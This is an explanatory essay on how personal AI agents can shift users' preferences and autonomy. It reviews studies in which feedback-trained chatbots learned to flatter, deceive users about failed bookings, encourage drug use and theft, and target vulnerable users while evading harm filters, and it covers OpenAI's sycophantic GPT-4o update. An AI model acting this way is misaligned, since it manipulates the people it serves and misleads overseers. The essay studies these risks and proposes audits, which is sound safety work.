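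Carroll and colleagues also use two invented people to show that ratings alone can't determine whether a system should influence a user. Bob would hate for an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but once he believed them he would want more. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her off the couch, but once she has exercised she is glad it did. Carroll and colleagues give both cases exactly the same ratings, so any formula that uses only the ratings must treat them alike, even though many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might well want it to nudge Diana.

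### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an agent could pursue when preferences change. The table applies them to Mara's dinners.

| Objective | Whose values score each dinner | What Mara's agent does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers on that evening | Persuades her, then orders in | Rewards influence that pays off later |
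| Final reward | Hers at the end | Persuades her, then orders in | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Teaches her to cook | Holds her to old values if she changes her mind |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the agent | Teaches her to cook, if her values would have stayed the same | Gives no credit for helping her to better values |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers on that evening, but the agent may not alter how they develop | Nothing, if cooking would change her tastes | Often rules out useful help |
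| Myopic reward | Hers now, for the next step only | Nothing, if her first attempts at cooking would go badly | Can't invest in anything slow, and may still use influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Nothing | Often permits only inaction |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time already come close to using real-time reward. Standard RLHF comes close to using final reward, because raters judge an answer after it has already affected them.

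One remedy is to judge outcomes by the user's initial values, so that the agent gains nothing by changing later ones, though it may still change them while pursuing another goal. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An assistant that serves his initial values encourages him to start, and keeps encouraging him once he is a poet and hates it, because it considers only his original ambition.

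The natural shifts objective leads to the same bad advice, since Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. It can also go wrong for Mara. If there was an even chance she would have come to prize convenience on her own, ordering in would score 6 on average, pasta 5 and cooking 4. The agent would then order in even if she still wanted to cook.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A plan passes only if it rates at least as highly as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, the agent picks one that no other can improve on by some values without doing worse by others. Mara's cooking fails because convenience-loving Mara would rate it below pasta, and ordering in fails by her present values. Mixing the two fails as well. If she cooked two evenings in three and ordered in on the third, the average rating would be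 5 by her present values but only 4.3 by the convenience-loving ones. So the agent leaves her with her pasta, ruling out the cooking lessons because of values she would hold only if someone talked her into them.

These results come from small invented examples in which the agent knows exactly what everyone wants and how that would change, so they prove that each objective can fail but not that it often would. Mara could also easily say "I'd like to become someone who enjoys cooking", but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express preferences about how one's preferences change. Such a statement wouldn't settle every case, but it would give the agent a better reason to influence her than a forecast that she will be pleased afterwards.

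### What chatbots learned from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate people if their ratings were its reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the Llama model using the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

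| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or take drugs, and likes encouragement | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, and would enjoy it at first | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
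| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the chatbot could learn only from random variation in its own replies. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. Versions of Google's Gemma-2 with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

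Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" because the chatbot exploits weaknesses in how people rate it. They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to the person, such as the change in Mara's taste in dinners.

In the first round of experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth, so the researchers made most of the therapy users prefer good advice and left a vulnerable minority who rewarded encouragement. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, and the vulnerable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and behaved well with everyone else.

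Targeting vulnerable users raises the chatbot's average rating because it doesn't lower the ratings from everyone else. Suppose vulnerable users rate harmful encouragement one point higher than good advice, and all other users rate it one point lower. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 0.96, while encouraging only the vulnerable 2% would raise it by 0.02, a tiny gain but the largest the chatbot can get.

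The chatbot learned to target vulnerable users even without being told they were gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the only clue was their favourite colour, red for the vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the vulnerable users faster than before. When users started with identical profiles and messages, it had to work out their type from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. A personal agent with months of memory would have much better evidence of whether its user is vulnerable.

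### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

The second was a filter, in which another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and vetoed harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried a simple prompt, a prompt with written principles, and a five-point harm scale, and also tried using vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful habits from the borderline ones that remained.

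In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success. It learned instead to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Users would soon have discovered a false claim, but they might never notice this tactic. The filter missed it even though its instructions explained that the user couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

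Standard tests didn't catch the problem either. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxic language, and when only 2% of users had been vulnerable, there was no difference in scores. Safety examples improved the scores of chatbots that were still harmful in the therapy setting, which could give a developer false confidence.

The researchers also asked the chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. This reasoning usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes supported deceiving people for their supposed benefit. The researchers caution that it may not reflect what actually produced the reply, so it is weak evidence of intent. A builder who relied on it could judge an agent to be well-intentioned even though it encouraged people to take drugs.

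The experiments involved no real people, and their settings rewarded manipulation. The booking tool always failed, and trying something harmful always led to a good experience at first. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the 2% result requires only a few real users to reward bad advice, which seems likely enough. Their experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in products.

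Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions, though the stakes were lower. A much larger case followed at OpenAI a few months later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

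OpenAI had combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal from users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

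OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new version had looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company trusted the evaluations and the A/B test over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

As in the simulated experiments, user ratings were part of the reward, and the usual tests missed the harm. But OpenAI did not report a comparison that removed only the ratings from the reward, so we can't tell from its account how much of the change they caused. It also did not report whether the model treated some users worse than others, which the average results of an A/B test would not have shown.

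*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe as saying that including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. A personal agent could take both views into account by treating a thumbs down as a reason to look for a mistake, without treating a thumbs up as a reward.

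After the episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### What later ratings can't fix

Long-term satisfaction is a better training target than an immediate thumbs up. As in the shopping study, measuring satisfaction later removes the agent's incentive to make false promises that the user will eventually check.

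Waiting for the user's rating doesn't remove the agent's incentive to change her standards. In practice, this is the final reward objective, which judges a choice by the standards the user ends up with. If the agent has persuaded Mara to value convenience highly, she can know every fact about the takeaway and still rate it 9. Waiting may even help the agent by giving it more time to persuade her.

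Later ratings also fail when the user never learns what they missed, as with the overpriced dishwasher. The traveller who decided against New York may be content with the chatbot's advice a month later because they haven't found out that the booking tool had failed.

Mara's agent could ask her to rate the dinners by the values she wrote down in January. That would reveal the change, since she would have to give the takeaways a 3. But an agent that had to maximise the January rating would hold her to those values even after she had changed her mind for good reasons. Her January values are therefore more useful as a warning than as a target. When the two ratings differ widely, someone should find out what changed her mind and what part the agent played.

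### Countermeasures

A reward can leave out gains that come from changing the user. For Mara's dinners, it would count the three points lost on the food and ignore the six gained by changing her values, so persuasion would score worse than doing nothing. But this requires an estimate of what she would have valued without the agent, which is hard to define after two years of use. A company could compare users with similar people who have no agent, but that gives only an average. Even a good estimate removes only the reward for changing her. An agent that suggests takeaways because they are easy to arrange may still change her tastes by accident.

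A builder can also base the reward on measures that the agent can't alter. A separate program could ask Mara a fixed question at a fixed time, so the agent couldn't edit her answers or choose when she was asked. In the booking experiment, checking the airline's records would have kept the agent from earning rewards by falsely claiming success. Secure measures protect the report from tampering, but they don't ensure that the agent has the right goal or prevent it from manipulating the user. For example, a reward for confirmed bookings might teach the agent to push people into trips they don't want.

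Shortening the agent's horizon, the number of future steps that count towards its reward, also has mixed effects. Carroll and colleagues identify three:

- The agent can't learn influence that takes longer than its horizon, such as changing someone's mind over ten conversations.
- It may not have time to profit from influence that costs something at first. With real-time reward, Mara's agent gains nothing by persuading her if it looks only two evenings ahead.
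- It can't see harm that appears later. Clickbait gets a click today and makes people trust the site less next month, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Mara's reminders showed the third effect on a small scale, since an agent that looked one day ahead kept sending them after they had almost stopped working. A short horizon doesn't reliably prevent manipulation either. The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to manipulate users from conversations in which they replied only once or twice. But a long horizon can also favour manipulation. Carroll and colleagues prove this for real-time reward in simple cases where a user has two possible sets of values and can't return to the first after changing. Over a long enough period, real-time reward will favour influencing the user whenever the average reward after the change is higher than the best available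 without it. This condition holds for Mara's agent, where the rewards are 9 and 6.

Auditing subgroups separately can reveal harm that is hidden in the overall average. Suppose reviewers flag every harmful conversation and, by mistake, 5% of harmless ones. If training makes an agent harm the 2% of users who are vulnerable and nobody else, the share of all conversations flagged rises only from 5% to 6.9%. With 500 conversations before training and 500 after, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. Among vulnerable users, the share would rise from 5% to 100%, and ten conversations with them would be enough to notice the change.

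But the auditor has to know which group of users to examine, and the group may be defined by a trait few auditors would think to check, such as favourite colour. A more systematic method is to send the agent the same request many times, change one detail of the user's profile each time, and compare the answers. Williams and colleagues did this with the case of a man who was tempted to use methamphetamine again. The chatbot encouraged him when his profile described him as dependent on its guidance, and challenged him when it described him as open to other ways of managing stress. They warn that such checks need cases similar to those in the training data, and usually only the developer has that data.

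When an agent learns only from Mara, an audit can't compare subgroups of users, but the agent might still learn that she agrees to almost anything at eleven at night. The audit should therefore compare the agent's advice when she is tired or upset with its advice on an ordinary morning.

None of these measures is sufficient, and the filtered booking chatbot is a good reason not to rely on a single check. Limiting what the agent can vary is cruder but probably more dependable. When Mara's agent tested its reminders, it could change the time but not the wording, so it had no chance to learn which words frighten her. But it also couldn't discover better wording, so Mara or someone else would have to write it.

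### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems outright. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, explains that the conditions are cumulative, so all of them must hold. In the wording that appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, they come to this:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
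2. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" suggest that nobody has to intend the distortion, but "purposefully" suggests the opposite. The European Commission issued non-binding guidelines in February 2025 (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*), but commentators disagree about what they require. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reads them as covering manipulation by the system itself, even if no human intends to manipulate or cause harm. DLA Piper (2025) took a similar view of intent to deceive under the draft guidelines, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* agrees that the ban can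 apply without an intention to manipulate. But according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the ban covers purposefully manipulative techniques only if the provider or deployer intends significant harm. The first reading fits "or the effect" better. The difference is crucial for a learning agent, because the second reading would exempt most manipulation that nobody planned.

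Even on the broader reading, the harm threshold excludes most of what might happen to Mara. A frightening message that makes her go without a coffee does no significant harm, and neither does a month of takeaways that she would once have rated 3. The chatbot that encouraged a pharmacist to steal medication is a much stronger case, though its maker could still argue that the pharmacist was already considering the theft and might have committed it anyway.

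Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities to distort behaviour and cause significant harm. According to EPR's summary, the vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The simulated therapist learned to target gullibility and dependence on a chatbot, which aren't on that list. Users with those traits would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a) unless they also belonged to a listed group.

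Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, a page on an independent website about the Act. The page also says that consent does not make a prohibited practice lawful. If an agent's methods met all the conditions for prohibition, its maker couldn't defend them by saying that Mara had agreed to be influenced.

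## Checking that the user still decides

Suppose Mara's agent never deceives or frightens her, and its advice is nearly always good. After two years she asks it what to cook, how to answer her sister and whether to apply for a promotion, and she usually does what it suggests. Nobody has manipulated her, but it is hard to tell whether she is still running her own life or just carrying out the agent's plans for it.

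To find out whether a user still makes her own decisions, someone would have to check whether her choices express values she endorses, whether she still has real options, and whether she could still judge well without help. She could pass any one of these checks and fail the others.

### What philosophers have meant by autonomy

The idea that choices should express endorsed values owes much to Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. An addict who hates his craving takes the drug because he wants it, but he doesn't want to want it. Gerald Dworkin described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. On this view, Mara's Thursday coffee is autonomous if, on reflection, she is content to trade some sleep for an hour with her friend. But an agent could shape her reflection as well as her desires.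 John Christman therefore also asks how a person acquired a value, and whether they would reject it if they knew its origin.

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy also requires an adequate range of options. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food, whose only decisions are ones like whether to eat now or later. The man may endorse each of these choices, but he has almost no control over his life. More choices of the same kind wouldn't help him, just as a hundred brands of coffee would add little to Mara's autonomy.

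Diana Meyers treats autonomy as a set of skills, such as working out what one cares about and imagining alternatives. People develop these skills by using them, so Mara could lose some of them even if all her decisions turned out well.

But deferring to a good adviser can itself be an autonomous choice. Nobody has time to work everything out alone, and Mara already trusts her pharmacist. If she would rather think about her work than about dinner, letting the agent plan her meals expresses her values. Dworkin argued that autonomy can't require people to make up their minds independently of everyone else, because that would rule out loyalty and commitment. Raz held that people are justified in following an authority when doing so helps them act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgement would. He made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important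 than deciding correctly, which plausibly include choosing a partner but not choosing a bus route.

Robert Paul Wolff took the stricter view that an autonomous person may do what someone else says, but never merely because they said it. That seems too strict for small choices like bus routes. A more practical worry is that Mara can safely defer to her agent only if she would notice its advice getting worse, and she may lose the judgement to notice if she stops using it. Patients have the same problem with doctors and manage it with second opinions, track records and professional rules. Mara would need something similar for her agent.

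### Signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for such problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors list Anthropic as their affiliation. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't their own, or their actions conflict with their values. By this definition, a prisoner can be fully empowered within his situation, and losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see clearly or to act on their values. We can therefore learn much from the study about endorsed values but little about options or skills.

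A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the disempowerment potential of the rest from "none" to "severe". Potential means an opportunity for harm, which may never occur. A doctor, for example, has the potential to disempower a patient, because the doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. The rate depended heavily on the topic. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A personal agent deals mostly with relationships and lifestyle. If the 8% applied to Mara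 and she had one such conversation a week, about four a year would have at least moderate potential for distortion. In some of the conversations studied, people asked for word-for-word messages to a romantic interest, appeared to send them as written, and came back for the next one.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, whether the risk was to their beliefs, value judgements or actions.

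The pattern changed when the conversation showed that the harm had happened. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the AI drafted, then written things like "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of those beliefs, and most still held them.

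The ratings for actions are low partly because the classifier recognised such cases largely by the user's regret, so they don't show that most people who follow a script come to regret it. The result for beliefs is more worrying for an agent that relies on hindsight, because people can't report a mistake they haven't noticed. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations showed signs of actual harm involving beliefs, and 0.018% showed signs of actual harm involving actions. These are probably undercounts, since someone who regrets a message may never return to the chat to mention it.

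The ratings are rough. More than 95% fell within one severity level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could rate many moderate cases as mild and still reach that figure. Each conversation was also rated in isolation, so the study can't show whether anyone's judgement got worse over months.

### Effects of exposure and effects of personalisation

Mara talks to her agent every day, and it has a lot of information about her. The conversations and the information could each affect her decisions. Four studies from 2026 help separate these effects.

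*Tailored to you* reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed their relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. The model received summaries of earlier sessions for one group, a summary of a long questionnaire for another, and nothing about the user for a control group.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that recruited 1,400 people, of whom 1,364 were included in the analysis. Most had 12 conversations with GPT-4o about personal dilemmas. The researchers instructed the model to affirm users' views in one group, stay neutral in a second and challenge users' views in a third. A fourth group had no conversations. The model kept no memory between sessions.

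In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used software to block access.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 participants ranked three real but anonymised drug companies as investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4 in a single conversation, and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned by rotation, so moving towards it didn't mean making a better decision. For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their job, age, income, household and values.

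| Study | Comparison | Main change | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tailored to you* | Later sessions with earlier ones | Closeness, perceived competence and willingness to follow advice rose in every group | Repeated exposure |
| *Tailored to you* | Personalised models with the control | Less willingness to follow advice at first; no difference in closeness or regret | Personalisation, or the instructions for it |
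| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming AI with neutral AI | Preference for advice from friends and family over AI shrank by 0.37 points out of 7; satisfaction with social life was 5.51 instead of 5.70 | Repeated exposure to affirmation |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI with one day | Less loneliness, by 0.10 standard deviations; greater felt competence and autonomy two weeks later, by 0.18 | Removal of AI |
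| Rahman and colleagues | Tailored arguments with untailored ones | 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% | Personalisation |

The exposure effects in the DeepMind trial are trends over five days, and the trial had no group that went without AI. The topic changed each day and people answered the same questions repeatedly, so either could have contributed to the trends. The personalisation result is also odd, because the group with memory was less willing to follow advice on the first day, before there was anything to remember. This suggests that the wording of the model's instructions was responsible.

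By the end of that trial, participants also said they were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. Comfort with human advisers had fallen in the control and memory groups but not in the questionnaire group, so personalisation in general can't explain the fall. If Mara became less comfortable asking her friends, she would lose the obvious alternative to the agent.

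The task that came closest to testing judgement had the AI suggest new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People in the personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did. This is mildly reassuring about people's ability to spot bad ideas, but the task didn't test whether they could come up with good ones.

The effects Ibrahim and colleagues found are small. The shift towards AI advice appeared early and persisted, so the trial doesn't show that it keeps growing. The dilemmas also involved questionable plans, such as refusing to help someone, where affirmation is likely to do the most harm. But letting users choose the AI's style may not protect them, because in a separate study of 500 people who tried all three versions, 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one.

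Zhao and colleagues' result on autonomy is the most relevant, but it is also one of the weakest. The 14-day and one-day groups did not differ significantly when the 14 days ended. A difference appeared only at the follow-up, when people were free to use AI again, and it was right at the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests. By then, 76% of the 14-day group were still taking part, compared with 66% of the one-day group, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. The questionnaire also measured how autonomous people felt, and someone who has just managed two weeks without AI may feel more capable without judging any better.

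Rahman and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on the effects of personalisation, because the facts and recommendations were the same with and without tailoring. People who heard tailored arguments felt more influenced (5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46), but they rated the AI no differently on seven other measures, including trust and whether its ranking was right. A developer who looked only at those seven ratings would have missed the effect. However, tailoring made no detectable difference to how likely people said they were to invest in each company, and nobody had money at stake, so its influence on real investments could be much smaller.

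### How repeating what worked narrows the options

None of these trials measured whether people's options shrank. An agent that learns from outcomes could easily shrink them, because it learns only about the options it tries.

Suppose Mara wants ideas for her free evenings. There are twelve activities, and she would enjoy each of them 60% of the time. The agent starts with an estimate of 50% for each and always suggests the activity with the highest estimate. If the first one goes well, its estimate rises and the agent suggests it again. The agent moves on only when an activity has failed more often than it has succeeded. For a success rate $p$ above one half, the chance that this ever happens is

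$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With $p$ = 60%, that is two thirds. Each activity the agent tries therefore has a one-in-three chance of becoming permanent. On average, the agent settles on one after trying three of the twelve, and Mara never hears about the other nine. She enjoys 60% of her evenings, as she would with any other mix, so the outcome record shows no loss.

Exploration would help, but an agent with a short horizon would still stop recommending an evening class that is tiring for the first two months but rewarding for years afterward.

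Some of this narrowing would remain after the advice stopped, because friends stop inviting someone who always declines. Mara's tastes may also adapt to what is left, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Jon Elster used that fable to argue that satisfaction is a poor guide to what people have lost. Asking Mara whether she is happy with her evenings might therefore not reveal what she has lost.

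The agent can measure the variety of its own suggestions. If $p_i$ is the share of suggestions that go to option $i$, the effective number of options is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If the agent suggests four activities equally often, the figure is 4. If one of them gets 85% of the suggestions and the others get 5% each, the figure falls to about 1.4. Counting suggestions is better than counting choices, because Mara may freely pick the same thing every week from a long list. But the formula treats twelve similar takeaways as twelve options, so someone has to group them sensibly first.

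### Asking the user to reason first

Mara would get more practice at judging if she gave her own view before hearing the agent's. Doing so would also leave a record of what she would have done without advice.

In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) went further and built an agent that gives no advice. They recruited 128 people facing a major decision, such as whether to have a child or leave a job. Each person first wrote down their thoughts without help, then answered questions for at least ten turns.

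The agent sorts a person's thoughts into categories, mainly feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience. It gives category $k$ a score of

$$S_k = \sum_{i \in k} \left(1 + |E_i|\right)$$

where $|E_i|$ is the number of supporting details attached to thought $i$. If Mara were considering a job in another city and wrote three practical points with two supporting details between them, outside circumstances would score 5. One feeling with no explanation would score 1, and past experience would score 0. The agent alternates at random between asking about a neglected category, here past experience, and asking her to develop a thought she has barely explained.

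Half the participants used this agent, and the other half used one with the same language model and a general instruction to broaden and deepen the person's thinking, but without the scores. With Reflecti-Mate, 72% agreed that the questions helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% for the simpler agent. Similar shares said the questions helped them elaborate (72% with Reflecti-Mate and 79% with the simpler agent). The simpler agent drew people towards analytical language, however they had started out, while Reflecti-Mate preserved more of the differences between them. An agent can therefore make people's reasoning more alike even if it only asks questions.

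There is little evidence that this improves decisions. Reflecti-Mate's scripted questions were about people's "gut feelings" and what their "heart wants", so their agreement with a statement about heads, hearts and guts is unsurprising. The language analysis counted types of words, which may not reflect how people were thinking. Everyone wrote down their thoughts first, so the trial can't show whether doing so helps. Tarvirdians and colleagues also didn't measure what people decided or how it turned out. Ten participants said they had expected advice or were frustrated that the agent only asked questions.

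Mara's agent could take a middle course. It could ask which way she is leaning and why, and then give its advice. If both views are numbers, the weight she gives the advice is

$$W = \frac{\text{final view} - \text{first view}}{\text{advice} - \text{first view}}$$

Rahman and colleagues used a version of this for rankings. If Mara first guesses that skipping coffee will gain her 10 minutes of sleep, the agent says 30, and she settles on 25, then $W$ is 0.75. If $W$ is close to 1 on every subject for months, she may have stopped weighing the advice, or she may have good reason to trust it. The agent can't tell which from $W$ alone. Asking for her first guess would be tiresome for every small choice, so it is best kept for subjects where she wants to stay in practice.

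### A check the agent could run

An agent could combine three fairly cheap measures.

| Measure | What the agent does | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions without advice | Randomly picks one in ten everyday decisions and holds back its advice until Mara has chosen | Judgement that is getting worse | Major decisions, which are too rare to sample, and any extra effort she makes because she knows it is a test |
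| Record of overrides | Logs the options it showed and whether Mara followed, changed or rejected its suggestion | Automatic agreement, or a shrinking list of options | Questions she never thinks to ask, and influence from how the agent framed the options |
| Endorsement question | Asks every three months whether she still wants the goal, and why | A goal she has outgrown | Values the agent has changed, and alternatives she has forgotten |

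The agent should record some of Mara's decisions on a subject before it starts advising her on it, so that it has a baseline for the decisions she later makes without advice. It also needs to judge those decisions by something other than agreement with its own advice, because she could score well just by copying its habits. The best test is whether she can predict clear results, such as whether she will sleep more than seven hours if she goes out tonight. Holding back advice at random is an experiment, so she has to consent to it, and the agent should never hold back a safety warning.

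This measure detects changes slowly. If the share of good decisions fell from 80% to 60%, the agent would need about 80 unaided decisions before the fall and 80 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At two a week, collecting each set would take about nine months. A decline may also be harmless. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Mara should therefore say in advance which skills she wants to keep.

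The number of overrides means little by itself. Suppose the agent makes 100 suggestions, of which 20 are poor, and Mara rejects ten, an override rate of 10%. If eight of those ten were poor, she is catching 40% of the poor suggestions and rejecting only 2.5% of the good ones. If only two were poor, she is rejecting 10% of each, which is no better than rejecting at random.

To tell them apart, someone has to judge which suggestions were poor, and the agent usually can't observe how a rejected suggestion would have worked out. Mara could review a small sample of the suggestions a month later, ideally without seeing which ones she had followed. The agent shouldn't deliberately make bad suggestions to test her. Its reward also shouldn't depend on the override rate, because it could lower the rate by pressing her harder or raise it by giving worse advice.

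The agent should ask the endorsement question before giving any progress report, and show Mara her earlier answer only after she has given the new one. If her answer has changed, the agent should ask Christman's question of how she came to think differently. She may not know, and recognising the agent's influence may not be enough for her to resist it. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study felt more influenced by tailored arguments but still moved towards the AI's ranking. Talking to a friend who knew her before she had the agent could reveal changes she can't see herself.

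Mara should get the results, with their uncertainty, and decide what to do about them. If she rarely overrides the agent but still endorses her goals and decides well without it, she is probably deferring by choice. If her unaided decisions are getting worse on a subject she wanted to stay good at, the agent can ask more often for her view before giving its own, or stop advising on that subject for a while. If its suggestions have narrowed, it can bring back options it dropped after only one or two tries. She may also decide that she doesn't mind getting worse at meal planning.

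## Giving the user control over what the agent learns

Suppose the check shows that in spring, Mara's agent stopped suggesting evening classes after she came home tired from two of them. She can tell it to start again, but whether that works depends on where the agent stored what it learned and what it has since based on that information. A "forget" button may delete one copy and leave several others.

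The table lists eight controls and what the software needs for each one to work. The last column shows what OpenAI's help pages described for ChatGPT in autumn 2026.

| Control | What the system needs | ChatGPT in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| See what it learned, and from what | A link from each conclusion to the events behind it | A memory summary, and a list of sources under some answers |
| Correct it | A way to recalculate everything that used the wrong entry | A box for corrections, and an editable summary |
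| Limit it to one area of life | A label on every entry, and a filter that runs before the model sees any | Project-only memory |
| Pause learning | Separate switches for reading and writing, and a mark on the paused period | Temporary chats, or memory off |
| Approve an update | A waiting area where changes have no effect yet | A notice when it saves or updates a saved memory |
| Undo an update | Earlier versions, and a record of what changed | Version history for saved memories, on some plans |
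| Delete it | A list of every copy and everything derived from it | Separate deletion of memories, chats and files |
| Take it elsewhere | An export that another agent can use | The memory page describes none |

Other assistants handle memory differently. In spring 2026, Glasp, which makes a note-saving tool and so has a stake in the comparison, described Claude's memory as readable files that users could edit, and Gemini's as an automatic profile that users couldn't see. Either may have changed since.

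### Seeing and correcting what the agent learned

A useful entry about Mara's coffee would give the estimate of 21 minutes. It would also show the 36 nights of data and the average from other people that the agent combined to produce it, so that Mara could judge whether to believe it. Finally, it would list whatever now depends on the estimate, such as the 11:30 reminder.

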